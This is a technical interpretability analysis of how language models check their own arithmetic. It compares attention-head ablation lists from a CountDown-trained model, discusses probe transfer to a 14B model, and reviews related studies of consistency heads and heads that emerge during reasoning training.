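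Interactions between heads could matter a great deal for a check that compares two numbers. Suppose a neuron has $g = (1, 0)$ and $u = (0, 1)$, and one head writes (2, 0) while another writes (0, 2). Either output alone gives an activation of zero, but together they give 3.52. Disabling either head would switch the neuron off, yet both heads have a weight score of zero if each can write only in its own dimension. If one head supplied the target and another the result of the attempt, a search that scores heads one at a time could miss both.

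### Dependence on the probe

The weight rules depend on the probe because they start from neurons that it selected. A different probe could yield different neurons, and so a different ranking of heads. When a weight rule and the probe rule both select a head, this is therefore weaker confirmation than if two separately derived methods had selected it.

The amount of shared information depends on the neurons' weights. The probe rule compares a head with the "found" direction, whereas the weight rules compare it with the gate and up vectors of neurons that write in that direction. If a neuron reads and writes along similar directions, the two comparisons are nearly the same. If it reads something different, such as evidence of a match between two numbers, the weight rules can find heads that the probe rule would miss. Measuring the cosine similarity between each valid-answer neuron's output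 vector and its gate and up vectors would show which case applies.

### Activations after the heads are disabled

The evidence for a real link between the heads and the neurons comes from running the model. When Lee and colleagues disabled L17H14, L17H11 and L17H10, the activations of the top valid-answer neurons dropped. Where an activation fell below zero, a neuron that had promoted words like "yes" would have begun to promote their opposites.

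Unlike the weight score, this measurement includes the effects of attention to real tokens, every normalisation step, and the layers between the heads and the neurons. Removing the heads that the score selected changed the neurons' activations, which the score alone did not guarantee.

But the drop doesn't confirm that the link is direct, or that the score measures it well. The valid-answer neurons favour words for success, and many are in the layers where the verdict becomes visible. Any intervention that makes the model reject a correct answer might reduce their activations, including disabling heads chosen by attention density. The paper doesn't compare the drop with the effect of disabling those heads or random ones.

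The researchers could test the score more directly by disabling each candidate head separately and measuring the average drop in the same neurons' activation. If the score predicts influence, disabling higher-scoring heads should cause larger drops. To isolate a head's direct effect, they could subtract its actual output only from the input to the valid-answer neurons, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. A large drop would show that the head's output directly affects those neurons.

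## How far the seven head lists agree

Attention density, probe similarity and the two weight rules measure different properties of a head, so they could easily rank the same candidates differently. Lee and colleagues tried all of them on the CountDown model. For each ranking, they disabled heads from the top down until verification failed on every test problem, and an appendix to their paper lists the disabled heads. The appendix doesn't compare the lists, so the overlaps, probabilities and rank comparisons below are new calculations from the printed lists.

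### The seven lists

Four of the lists come from Equation 8 with different values of $N$, the number of valid-answer neurons that the weight score averages over. The other three come from attention density, similarity to the mean gate and up weights, and similarity to the probe. Each number below is a head's position on a list as printed in the paper, and a dash means the head is not on that list.

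| Head | Eq. 8, N = 50 | Eq. 8, N = 100 | Eq. 8, N = 200 | Eq. 8, N = 300 | Density | Gate-and-up | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of list | 15 | 6 (printed as 100) | 3 | 12 | 8 | 17 | 17 |
| L4H3 | – | – | – | – | 7 | – | – |
| L4H5 | – | – | – | 10 | – | – | 7 |
| L5H14 | – | – | – | 4 | 5 | – | 10 |
| L5H15 | 14 | – | – | 2 | – | 13 | 13 |
| L10H5 | 6 | – | – | – | – | – | 14 |
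| L11H8 | 3 | – | – | – | – | 6 | – |
| L12H3 | 1 | – | – | – | – | 8 | – |
| L12H8 | 2 | 3 | – | – | – | 3 | – |
| L13H3 | 12 | – | – | 8 | 3 | – | – |
| L13H5 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 12 |
| L13H6 | 13 | – | – | 5 | 4 | 14 | 17 |
| L15H8 | – | – | – | 7 | – | 12 | 8 |
| L15H15 | – | – | – | – | – | 9 | 15 |
| L17H1 | 4 | 2 | – | – | – | – | – |
| L17H3 | 5 | 1 | – | 11 | – | 10 | – |
| L17H10 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 2 | – | 6 |
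| L17H11 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 6 | – | 15 | 5 |
| L17H13 | 9 | – | – | – | – | – | 4 |
| L17H14 | 15 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| L18H3 | – | – | – | – | – | 1 | – |
| L18H7 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| L19H8 | 11 | – | – | 9 | 6 | 17 | – |
| L19H13 | – | – | – | 3 | – | 16 | 16 |
| L21H2 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 2 |
| L21H7 | – | – | – | – | – | 2 | – |
| L21H10 | 10 | – | – | – | – | 7 | – |
| L21H14 | – | – | – | – | – | 4 | – |
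| L22H12 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 3 |
| L22H14 | – | – | – | – | 8 | 5 | 11 |

The paper's entry for $N = 100$ wrongly gives the count as 100. The entry names only six heads, and the candidate pool contains far fewer than 100. The value of $N$ was probably entered in the count column by mistake.

The size of the pool is also inconsistent. The appendix still gives the first version's figure of 25 heads instead of 33. The seven lists contain 29 different heads, so they can't all come from a pool of 25. The gate-and-up and probe lists alone contain 26, since each has 17 heads and they share eight.

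The calculations below therefore use 33. If that number is right, four candidates are on none of the lists. One of them is the candidate in layer 31, because every listed head is in layers 4 to 22.

### Heads that appear on several lists

L17H14 is the only head on all seven lists. L17H10 and L17H11 are on six each, with L17H10 missing from the gate-and-up similarity list and L17H11 from the density list. L13H6 is on five. Of the other 25 heads, 17 are on two to four lists and eight are on only one.

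The seven lists come from only four rules, so a head's appearance on all seven is weaker agreement than it sounds. Four of the lists use Equation 8, and the N = 200 list is a subset of each of the other three, so its three heads are the only ones all four share. A head can be on all seven lists only if it is one of these three and also appears on the density, gate-and-up and probe lists.

Suppose that each of these four lists were a random selection from the 33 candidates. A particular head would be on the N = 200 list with probability 3/33, on the density list with probability 8/33, and on each of the two long lists with probability 17/33. The expected number of heads on all four is

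$$33 \times \frac{3}{33} \times \frac{8}{33} \times \frac{17}{33} \times \frac{17}{33} \approx 0.19.$$

The probability of finding at least one such head is therefore at most 19%. L17H14's presence on every list is suggestive, but random selection would produce such a head fairly often.

The four lists from Equation 8 and the one from the probe all contain L17H10, L17H11 and L17H14. Since disabling those three heads is enough by itself, the other heads on these five lists may contribute nothing. The density and gate-and-up lists are the only evidence that a set without all three can work, and each still includes two of the three.

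All seven lists include L17H14, so no two are disjoint. The experiments therefore don't show that the model has two separate groups of heads, either of which would disable verification by itself. They were also unlikely to find such groups, because two lists of 17 from a pool of 33 heads must share at least one, and random lists of 8 and 17 would be disjoint only about once in 1,000 draws.

### Overlap compared with chance

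The density, gate-and-up and probe lists are the best test of whether different rules agree, because each uses its own measure. The density and gate-and-up lists share four heads (L17H14, L13H6, L19H8 and L22H14) and together contain 8 + 17 − 4 = 21 distinct heads. Their Jaccard overlap, the number of shared heads divided by the number on at least one list, is therefore 4/21, or 0.19.

A low value is hard to interpret without a baseline, partly because the value can't reach 1 when the lists differ in length. Even if all eight density heads were on the probe list, the overlap would be only 8/17, or 0.47.

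The baseline is the number of heads that random lists of the same lengths would share. If one list has $a$ heads, the other has $b$, and both come from a pool of $M$, then each head on the first list has a probability of $b/M$ of also being on the second. The expected number of shared heads is

$$E = \frac{ab}{M}.$$

For lists of 8 and 17 from a pool of 33, this is 8 × 17 / 33, or 4.1.

| Pair of rules | Shared heads | Jaccard overlap | Expected from 33 candidates | Expected from all 576 heads |
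|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and gate-and-up | 4 | 0.19 | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Density and probe | 5 | 0.25 | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Gate-and-up and probe | 8 | 0.31 | 8.8 | 0.5 |

Within the pool, the lists from these rules overlap about as much as random selections would. For the first pair, random lists would share at least four heads 69% of the time. For density and the probe, they would share at least five heads 38% of the time. Two random lists of 17 would share at least eight heads 81% of the time.

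The last column shows how much of the apparent agreement comes from the attention filter. If the rules had selected heads at random from the whole model, each pair of rules would share less than one head on average. The actual overlaps are 16 to 21 times larger. But Lee and colleagues applied the filter before ranking, so all three rules selected from the same 6% of the model's heads.

Agreement at the level of chance doesn't prove that the rankings are unrelated, because the lists are so long and the pool so small that moderate agreement would not be statistically significant. To reach significance at the 5% level, density would have to share seven of its eight heads with one of the 17-head lists, and the two 17-head lists would have to share 12 heads.

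The agreement remains weak despite the uncertainty about the pool. If the pool contained only the 29 heads that the lists name, the number of shared heads expected by chance would rise to 4.7 for the pairs that include density and 10.0 for the two long lists. The rules would then agree slightly less than expected by chance on two of the three pairs.

### Comparing the top of each ranking

Long lists can hide disagreement about which heads are most important, because a list that includes more than half of the candidates will contain many of the heads on any other list. Comparing the first eight heads of each list avoids this problem if the paper prints the heads in rank order. That seems likely, since the procedure adds heads from the top of a ranking and the printed lists don't follow layer numbers.

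In the top eight, the density list shares only L22H14 with the gate-and-up similarity list and only L17H10 with the probe list. The gate-and-up and probe lists share no heads. Two random rankings would share 1.9 of their top eight on average, so the three comparisons together would give about 5.8 shared heads instead of two. Still, it isn't especially rare for two random top eights to have no overlap, with a probability of about 8%.

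The eight heads in the first part of the gate-and-up list don't include L17H10, L17H11 or L17H14. The rule for that part ranks L17H14 eleventh and L17H11 fifteenth. Equation 8 uses the same neurons in the same role, but it ranks L17H14 first when $N$ is 200 or 300.

### One formula with four values of N

Equation 8's ranking also changes with the number of neurons, $N$. With $N = 50$, L12H3 ranks first and L17H14 fifteenth. With $N = 300$, L17H14 ranks first and L12H3 is not in the top 12. Only L17H11 is in the top eight for both settings. Changing $N$ can therefore reorder the top of the ranking as much as switching rules.

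The lists change less between neighbouring values of N. All six heads on the N = 100 list are also on the N = 50 list, and five of them are among its first eight. Some similarity is unavoidable if Lee and colleagues took the neurons closest to the probe each time, because the larger set of neurons would then include the smaller one. The full lists for N = 50 and N = 300 share eight heads, compared with 5.5 expected by chance.

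The next table compares the Equation 8 lists with those from the other three rules. Each cell gives the number of shared heads, followed by the number expected from a pool of 33.

| Equation 8 list | Density | Gate-and-up | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 50 | 5 (3.6) | 10 (7.7) | 7 (7.7) |
| N = 100 | 2 (1.5) | 4 (3.1) | 3 (3.1) |
| N = 200 | 2 (0.7) | 2 (1.5) | 3 (1.5) |
| N = 300 | 6 (2.9) | 8 (6.2) | 9 (6.2) |

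Most of these numbers are above chance. The clearest case is the N = 300 and density lists, which share six heads. Random lists of the same lengths would share that many only 1.5% of the time, but seven lists make 21 pairs, so one result this unlikely is not very surprising.

L17H10, L17H11 and L17H14 account for more than half of the excess. The nine comparisons at N = 50, 100 and 300 give a total of 54 shared heads, compared with an expected 42. Without those three heads, the total is 33, only slightly above the expected 28.

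### Heads with shared key and value weights

Two rules might select different heads that do similar work, since heads in the same group of eight share key and value weights. L17H10 and L17H11 are in the same group, but when density selects L17H10 and gate-and-up similarity selects L17H11, a comparison of individual heads counts this as a disagreement.

The lists overlap much more when we count groups instead of individual heads. The density heads come from six groups, all of which also appear on the probe list. The Jaccard overlap between these two lists rises from 0.25 to 0.60. It rises from 0.19 to 0.36 for the density and gate-and-up similarity lists, and from 0.31 to 0.53 for the two long lists.

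But random lists would look more alike too, because a list counts as including a group if it has just one head from it. The 29 named heads belong to just 15 groups. If each of the four unlisted candidates belongs to a separate group outside those 15, a random list of eight heads would share about 5.2 groups with a random list of 17, and two random lists of 17 would share about 9.2. Density shares five groups with gate-and-up similarity and six with the probe, and those two lists share eight with each other. Grouping heads by shared weights therefore doesn't reveal a hidden agreement between the rules.

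### An earlier selection by eye

Before the paper, a blog post from the same project, *The Role of Attention for TinyZero Countdown* (2025), used a much simpler method to pick 29 heads. Its author chose them from plots of attention patterns on a single problem, just after the model had correctly reached 62. Many of these heads attended to earlier occurrences of 62. The post calls the choice arbitrary and says a more systematic analysis would probably be necessary.

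Disabling these heads together had the same kind of effect as disabling the heads on the later lists. The model had originally written 68 − 11 + 5 = 62 and accepted it. With the heads disabled, it reached 62 but rejected it, tried the same combination again and rejected that too, then moved on to other combinations.

*The Role of Attention for TinyZero Countdown* selects 29 heads by eye. The seven lists together also happen to name 29, and 21 heads are in both sets. Two random sets of 29 heads from the whole model would share about 1.5 on average. The paper's selection includes L17H10, L17H11 and L17H14, seven of the eight density heads, and 11 of the 12 heads on the N = 300 list.

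This is good evidence that the heads attending to the target are easy to identify, since one example was enough to find most of them. It is much weaker evidence about which of those heads to choose, because both selections started from attention to the target. It also isn't independent confirmation from another model or task.

The eight heads that appear only in the blog post are L3H13, L4H0, L5H9, L10H0, L15H4, L17H9, L25H14 and L25H11. The two in layer 25 must have failed the paper's 10% filter, because the paper's only candidate after layer 22 is in layer 31. They may have failed because the filter counts only attention to the target in the prompt, while the plots show attention to every earlier 62, including the one in "(not 62)" on the previous line. Their attention may also have been unusually high on that one problem.

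### What the order of the lists implies

If the lists are in rank order, every shorter set of heads from the top of the same ranking must have fallen short of a perfect success rate, because the procedure would otherwise have stopped there. The table below gives the positions of the three layer-17 heads and the last head added to each list.

| List | L17H10 | L17H11 | L17H14 | Last head on the list |
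|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation 8, N = 50 | 7th | 8th | 15th | L17H14 |
| Equation 8, N = 100 | 4th | 6th | 5th | L17H11 |
| Equation 8, N = 200 | 3rd | 2nd | 1st | L17H10 |
| Equation 8, N = 300 | 12th | 6th | 1st | L17H10 |
| Density | 2nd | absent | 1st | L22H14 |
| Gate-and-up | absent | 15th | 11th | L19H8 |
| Probe | 6th | 5th | 9th | L13H6 |

Each of the four Equation 8 lists ends as soon as it includes all three heads. With N = 50, disabling the first 14 heads, including L17H10 and L17H11, did not give a perfect score until L17H14 was added. With N = 300, disabling the first 11 heads was not enough until L17H10 was added.

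This pattern would be unusual if the three heads had no special role. The N = 200 list contains only these three heads, so it can't test the pattern. If heads were placed at random on the other three lists, the probability that one of these three came last would be 3/15, 3/6 and 3/12 respectively. The probability of this happening on all three lists would be 2.5%. The true figure could be higher because the rankings come from the same formula and are not independent.

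The order of the heads also rules out some smaller sets. L17H14 comes first on the N = 200, N = 300 and density lists, and each required more heads, so disabling L17H14 alone does not give a perfect score. Disabling L17H11 as well is not enough either, because the N = 200 list has a third head after these two. The density list rules out L17H14 with L17H10 in the same way. No list starts with L17H10 and L17H11, so this pair has not been tested on its own.

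"Not enough" means only that a set did not get a perfect score. The appendix gives no success rates for these intermediate steps, so L17H14 alone might disable verification on almost all the problems or on very few.

The density list reaches a perfect score without L17H11, and the gate-and-up list does so without L17H10, so neither head has to be disabled. Every list includes L17H14, so we can't tell from them whether that head must be disabled too. Disabling the other 32 candidates while leaving L17H14 on would test this. If the model still rejected every correct answer, no head would be common to all disabling sets.

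The probe list is the hardest to reconcile with the others. Its first nine heads include L17H10, L17H11 and L17H14, but after disabling all nine, the researchers had to disable eight more to reach a perfect score. In the N = 200 result, disabling just those three was enough. If both results are right, also disabling the other six must have made the model accept at least one correct answer that it would otherwise have rejected.

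Such a reversal could happen if some of the six heads (L18H7, L21H2, L22H12, L17H13, L4H5 and L15H8) normally push the model towards "not", so that disabling them makes "this" more likely. A small difference in how the researchers scored the runs could also explain it, since the main text describes the three-head result as "near perfect" and the appendix requires a perfect rate that includes partial successes. Rerunning the test on the first nine probe heads, then switching the six back on one at a time, would distinguish these explanations.

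The result also means that when a large set of heads fails to disable self-verification, a smaller set inside it might still succeed. For example, the first 14 heads of the N = 50 list include L17H10 and L17H11, but the failure of all 14 together doesn't strictly rule out that pair.

### Missing repeats and baselines

All seven lists come from one trained model, one task and apparently one set of 300 test problems. Lee and colleagues report no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much each rule's list would change with different data. A difference between two rules' lists could therefore be a real disagreement or ordinary variation within each rule.

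Repeating the ranking on separate halves of the data, as *Thought Anchors* did for receiver heads, would help show how much a list changes when the rule stays the same. For CountDown, researchers could measure density on two sets of traces, or train two probes on different examples and derive a list from each. If two density lists shared seven heads but density and the probe shared only five, the disagreement would more likely reflect a real difference between the rules. If two density lists also shared only five, variation between samples might explain the disagreement.

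Researchers would also have to separate the ranking from the stopping rule, because a list's length affects its overlap with the others. With scores for all 33 candidates under each ranking rule, they could avoid this problem by comparing the complete rankings before disabling any heads.

The paper also doesn't test random rankings within the pool. If the model rejected every correct answer only when L17H10, L17H11 and L17H14 were all disabled, a random ranking of the 33 candidates would need 25.5 heads on average to include them. The lists of 3 to 17 heads would then be much shorter than expected by chance. But the density and gate-and-up lists show that other sets work too, so a random ranking would probably need fewer heads. Running the same procedure on a few hundred random orders would show how many heads a random ranking needs and how often L17H14 appears on the lists.

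## Verification heads in other models

All seven lists come from one model trained on one puzzle. To find out whether similar heads exist elsewhere, Lee and colleagues repeated the ablation test on Qwen2.5-3B as it was before the CountDown training, and on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model with 1,920 attention heads.

Neither model had learned the rigid CountDown layout, so the researchers put five worked examples in the prompt. Both models could then solve puzzles and mark each attempt the way the CountDown model did. With heads disabled, the models sometimes abandoned the layout, and the researchers counted those outputs separately.

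### The base model

In the base model, switching off the whole candidate pool still made the model reject nearly every correct solution, counting partial successes. Switching off only L17H14, L17H11 and L17H10 worked less often, although switching off these three is enough in the CountDown model. Lee and colleagues hypothesise that the base model already has a verification mechanism, and that reinforcement learning strengthens it until a few heads can control it.

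At least two other explanations are possible. The three heads came from a ranking based on the CountDown model's probe and weights, so the base model might depend on a different small set that nobody looked for. The prompts also differed. With five solved puzzles in the prompt, a model can both compare two numbers and copy how earlier attempts ended, and other heads may do the copying.

Giving the CountDown model the same five examples would show how much of the difference comes from the prompt. The hypothesis about training is also easy to test, because Equation 8 can be computed from little more than the weights. If reinforcement learning strengthened the three heads, their scores, computed with the same valid-answer neurons, should be higher after training than before.

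### Transferring the probe to a larger model

Equation 8 starts from valid-answer neurons, which require a probe to find. Lee and colleagues transferred the CountDown probe to the 14B model instead of training a new one. They used EMB2EMB, their earlier method, which relies on the observation that different language models often arrange their word vectors in similar ways.

The method takes the vectors of 100,000 randomly chosen tokens in both models and fits a matrix $T$ that turns one set into the other. If $e_i$ is the vector of token $i$ in the source model and $e'_i$ its vector in the target model, least squares gives

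$$T = \arg\min_T \sum_i \|T e_i - e'_i\|^2 .$$

Multiplying the CountDown probe by $T$ then gives a direction in the 14B model, even though the two models' vectors have different lengths.

The transferred probe picked out neurons that promote words relevant to verification. One in layer 32 promotes "success" and "succeeded", and one in layer 31 promotes "fails" and "not enough". Another, in layer 37, promotes "equal" and "same", which suits a comparison of two numbers.

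$T$ is fitted to word vectors, so it is most reliable for the part of the probe that corresponds to words. The transferred probe may find neurons that promote "success" in any context and miss those that the 14B model uses to judge an attempt. With the worked examples in the prompt, the 14B model writes "this" or "not" after each attempt, so those words could serve as labels for training a new probe on that model. Comparing the new probe with the transferred one would show how much the transfer lost.

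### Hundreds of heads in the 14B model

The five examples make the prompt much longer, which spreads each head's attention over more tokens. Lee and colleagues therefore lowered the threshold for the candidate pool from 10% to 5%. They also tried two other values.

| Attention threshold | Candidate heads | Result of disabling them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Not stated | 0.4% full success, 25% partial success |
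| 5% | 552 | Mostly partial success |
| 2.5% | Not stated | Many outputs abandon the layout |

They suggest that the 10% threshold fails because many heads give the target between 5% and 10% of their attention and compensate for the disabled heads. At 2.5%, the pool is so large that disabling it damages more than the verdict. The test therefore works only in a narrow range of thresholds, and even the 5% pool contains 29% of the model's heads.

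Ranking the 552 heads with Equation 8 reduced the set to 351, which gave a near-perfect success rate when partial successes count. Those 351 are still 18% of the model's heads, compared with 0.5% for the three heads in the CountDown model. The result supports the claim that heads attending to the target matter in a general reasoning model, but not the claim that a few of them control the check. However, 351 is only an upper limit on the number needed, because the ranking depended on a transferred probe and a poor ranking would make the list longer than necessary.

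Removing so many heads could also do general damage. When Bogdan and colleagues ablated 256 control heads throughout the text in the same 14B model, its maths accuracy fell. Lee and colleagues ablated heads only at the verdict, which should do less damage. Ablating random sets of 351 heads only at the verdict would measure how much.

The subset of 351 heads had a higher success rate than the full set of 552. Some of the other 201 heads may normally push the model towards "not", as some heads on the CountDown probe list seemed to.

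Most of the successes in the 14B model were partial. In the paper's example, the model marks a correct solution as "(not 62)" and then writes "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." Lee and colleagues think this hints at a larger verification circuit. Other components may have compensated for the disabled heads, but the heads are turned back on after the verdict, as in the CountDown test, and may have produced the correction.

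The difference between the models may also come from how often they reconsider what they have just written. Models distilled from R1 have learned to do this, which gives the 14B model a chance to correct a wrong verdict. The CountDown model almost always moves on to the next line.

### Error detection in four small models

Both follow-up tests used heads found by the same search method. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) used a different method and task to study how four small models detect errors in simple sums. The models were Qwen2.5-1.5B, its mathematical version Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-Mini. None is a reasoning model, and each judged solutions supplied in the prompt rather than its own.

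In a typical prompt, Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more. The prompt then gives a solution, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and ends with "The above reasoning is", which the model completes with a word such as "valid" or "invalid". The researchers introduced an error either in the sum (5 + 8 = 16, followed by 13 apples) or in the final answer (5 + 8 = 13, followed by 16 apples). They wrote eight templates with different wording and, for each template and type of error, generated 6,000 pairs of prompts, one with the error and one without.

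### Activation patching and edge attribution patching

Activation patching measures how much one component contributes to the difference between two prompts. It takes three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the component's activation.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace the component's activation with the stored one.

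If the output in the third run moves towards the clean output, the component carries some of the information that distinguishes the prompts. In this study the "clean" prompt is the one with the arithmetic error, because the behaviour of interest is answering "invalid".

Bertolazzi and colleagues wanted to test connections between components, known as edges, as well as the components themselves. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 84,715 edges at each token position, so a separate run for every edge would be very slow. They used edge attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass. The backward pass calculates the gradient, which is how quickly the output would change for a small change in each activation. If $P$ is the difference between the model's scores for the two answers, and $z$ is the activation sent along an edge, then

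$$\Delta P \approx (z_{\text{clean}} - z_{\text{corr}}) \cdot \frac{\partial P}{\partial z}\Big|_{z = z_{\text{corr}}} .$$

Suppose an activation is (1, 3) on the corrupted prompt and (2, 1) on the clean one, and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2). The change is (1, −2), so the estimated effect is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9.

The estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate between the corrupted value and the clean one, so an important edge can get a low score when the rate varies. For example, if $P = z^2$ and $z$ goes from 0 to 2, the true effect is 4, but the estimate is 0 because the gradient at 0 is 0.

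To turn the scores into a circuit, the researchers took the 100 edges with the largest absolute scores and then added 20 at a time. They stopped when the circuit reproduced between 99% and 101% of the full model's score difference, a measure called faithfulness:

$$F = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{d_i^{\text{circuit}}}{d_i^{\text{model}}},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the scores for the two answers on pair $i$. This resembles the stopping rule for the CountDown lists, but it asks whether the selected parts are sufficient for the behaviour, whereas disabling heads tests whether they are necessary.

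### Circuits that differ by template

The circuits contained between 100 and 900 edges, less than 0.1% of the total across all token positions. Their size varied with the wording of the problem. For errors in the sum, Qwen2.5-1.5B's circuit had 142 edges with one template and 721 with another, although the method and the arithmetic were the same. A list from a single template would therefore have been a poor guide to the mechanism.

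Bertolazzi and colleagues dealt with this by combining the eight circuits. For each edge $e$, they calculated the share of circuits that include it,

$$f(e) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \mathbb{1}[e \in C_i],$$

and kept the edges for which $f(e)$ reached a threshold $\tau$. They call the result a soft intersection. A threshold of 1/8 keeps every edge that appears in any circuit, and 8/8 keeps only those that appear in all of them.

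For errors in the final answer, the 53 edges common to all eight of Qwen2.5-1.5B's circuits were enough to achieve almost perfect faithfulness. Each circuit had 101 to 208 edges, so about half or more of its edges were unnecessary. For errors in the sum, the best compromise was to keep the 245 edges found in at least five circuits.

The two combined circuits share 49 edges, which make up 92% of the smaller circuit. Their Jaccard overlap is only 0.20 because the other circuit is nearly five times as large. Random circuits of these sizes would share less than one edge on average. The 49 edges alone recover 79% of the score difference for errors in the sum and 83% for errors in the answer. Here the model evidently uses much the same parts for both checks, even though the Jaccard overlap is no higher than for the CountDown lists.

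With a threshold of 6/7, the soft intersection of the seven CountDown lists would contain exactly L17H14, L17H10 and L17H11, though four of the lists come from one formula. Bertolazzi and colleagues varied the wording and kept the method fixed, so their eight circuits are easier to compare with each other. Running one CountDown ranking on several versions of the prompt would make the lists of heads easier to compare too.

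### Consistency heads

Many of the important edges connect to attention heads in the middle layers, at the position of the final answer. One of these heads, L12H2 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, attends from the digits of the final answer back to the digits of the sum. Qwen splits numbers into single digits, and all the numbers compared lie between 10 and 19, so only their second digits can differ.

L12H2 attends strongly between both pairs of digits when the sum and the answer agree, but only between the first digits when they differ. It also attends strongly between both pairs when the two numbers are wrong but equal, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples". Bertolazzi and colleagues call such heads consistency heads and found several in every model. They also found heads with the opposite pattern, which attend strongly when the numbers differ.

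If the models rely on consistency heads, they should miss an error that appears in both places. The table shows how often each model judged both prompts in a pair correctly, averaged over the eight templates.

| Model | Error only in the sum | Same error in sum and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5% | 41.0% |

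The researchers then ran each model on prompts with the same error in both places, but replaced the consistency heads' attention patterns with those from prompts with an error only in the sum. They patched six heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama, five in Phi and two in Qwen2.5-Math. Accuracy rose substantially in all four models, and by more than when the researchers patched the same number of other heads.

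This is good evidence that the heads influence the verdict, but the researchers also multiplied the copied attention by 3.1 to 3.4, depending on the model. A head's attention normally adds up to 1, so the patched heads produced far larger outputs than they ever would in ordinary use. The appendix gives no results without this scaling.

The control also used only one set of other heads per model, from different layers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, all six consistency heads are in layers 12 and 13, while the controls range from layer 1 to layer 27. Because the patch applied only to prompts with an error, anything that pushed the model towards "invalid" would have raised accuracy. The CountDown test has the same weakness in reverse, since it uses only correct attempts.

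### Checking before the sum is ready

All four models could complete "5 + 8 =" correctly every time, yet they failed to notice the error in "5 + 8 = 16". Bertolazzi and colleagues propose that the models check too early. They used edge attribution patching to find the circuits that calculate the sum, and these were mostly in higher layers than the circuits that detect errors. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a linear probe could read the correct result from the residual stream only in the higher layers. The consistency heads would therefore have finished their comparison before the model had calculated its own result.

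To test this, the researchers took the residual stream from layer 22 at the first digit of the written sum and added it to the stream in layer 1 at the second digit. At the first digit, the model is predicting the next one, so by layer 22 the stream should contain the correct second digit. Adding it at layer 1 makes this information available in time for the check. Accuracy on errors in both places rose by about 81 percentage points in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while accuracy on errors in the sum alone did not fall markedly. The gain was smaller in Llama.

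This experiment shows that the models can use a correct result if it arrives early enough. It is weaker evidence that timing explains the differences between models. Phi did best on errors in both places, and its middle layers contain some information about the correct result. But according to a caption in the appendix, probe accuracy was also moderate in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Math, which did worst.

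Bertolazzi and colleagues studied only the addition of two single-digit numbers, and they note that edge attribution patching does not guarantee a complete circuit. Larger models may calculate the sum earlier or check it differently.

### How this compares with CountDown

Both studies describe verification as a comparison between two written numbers, not a fresh calculation. The CountDown model can reject a correct attempt after miscalculating its result, and the four small models usually accept a wrong sum if the answer repeats it. The heads are also at a similar depth in the Qwen models, slightly before the middle (layer 17 of 36, and layers 12 and 13 of 28).

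A match in CountDown shows that the model has reached its goal, provided the arithmetic is right, because the user supplies the target. In the word problems, both numbers come from the solution under review, so a match shows only that the solution is consistent with itself.

Consistency heads also compare the digits through their attention, which varies in strength depending on whether the digits match. Bertolazzi and colleagues saw this by plotting the same head's attention with and without an error. Lee and colleagues did not make that comparison for the CountDown heads.

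A search that measured attention only from the verdict could miss the consistency heads. In the word problems, most of the important edges are at the digits of the final answer, several tokens before the verdict, and a smaller group in the higher layers at the last token produces the verdict word. In CountDown, the position equivalent to those digits is the last digit of the result, just before the bracket. Lee and colleagues' description of the probe data does not make clear whether the bracket has already appeared, so their measurements may include this position. Measuring attention separately at the last digit and after the bracket would show whether the candidate pool leaves out heads that compare the numbers earlier.

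### Heads that emerge during training

The base-model result raised the possibility that training concentrates verification in a few heads. *Thinking Sparks!* examined the broader question of how training for reasoning changes which heads a model uses. It compared Qwen2.5-Math models with versions trained by distillation, by supervised fine-tuning on written solutions, and by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

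The study used a refined version of edge attribution patching. Instead of taking the gradient only at the corrupted activation, it averages the gradient over $m$ steps along the straight line from the corrupted input $z'$ to the clean input $z$:

$$\mathrm{score}(u \to v) = (z_u - z'_u)\cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial (\text{input of } v)}\Big|_{z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')} .$$

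Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the output is from the clean output. Averaging the gradient along the path helps when the effect is curved. In the earlier example with $P = z^2$, the gradient rises from 0 to 4 along the path, so its average is about 2 and the estimate is about 4, which is correct.

For the trained model, the clean text was a typical opening of its own answers, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", and the corrupted text was the base model's opening, such as "To determine". The study counts a head as emergent if it appears in the trained model's circuit but not in the base model's. Because the study keeps only the highest-scoring edges, a head that was already active in the base model can seem to emerge when its score rises just past the cut-off.

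Distillation and fine-tuning added many heads, most of which stayed in the circuit. With GRPO, heads appeared and disappeared as the reward fluctuated, and the final set in the Qwen model was small. That small set is compatible with Lee and colleagues' suggestion that reinforcement learning produces a compact mechanism, although GRPO added far more heads in a small Llama model. The studies differ on where the heads come from. Lee and colleagues propose that training strengthens a mechanism the base model already has, whereas *Thinking Sparks!* describes heads that were negligible before training and became critical afterwards.

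The ablation results are mixed. The study zeroed roughly 5 to 10 heads at a time in two distilled R1 models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of competition problems.

| Heads zeroed | 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 1.5B, AMC | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| Emergent reasoning heads | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| Heads only in the base model's circuit | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
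| Heads from a trivia circuit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

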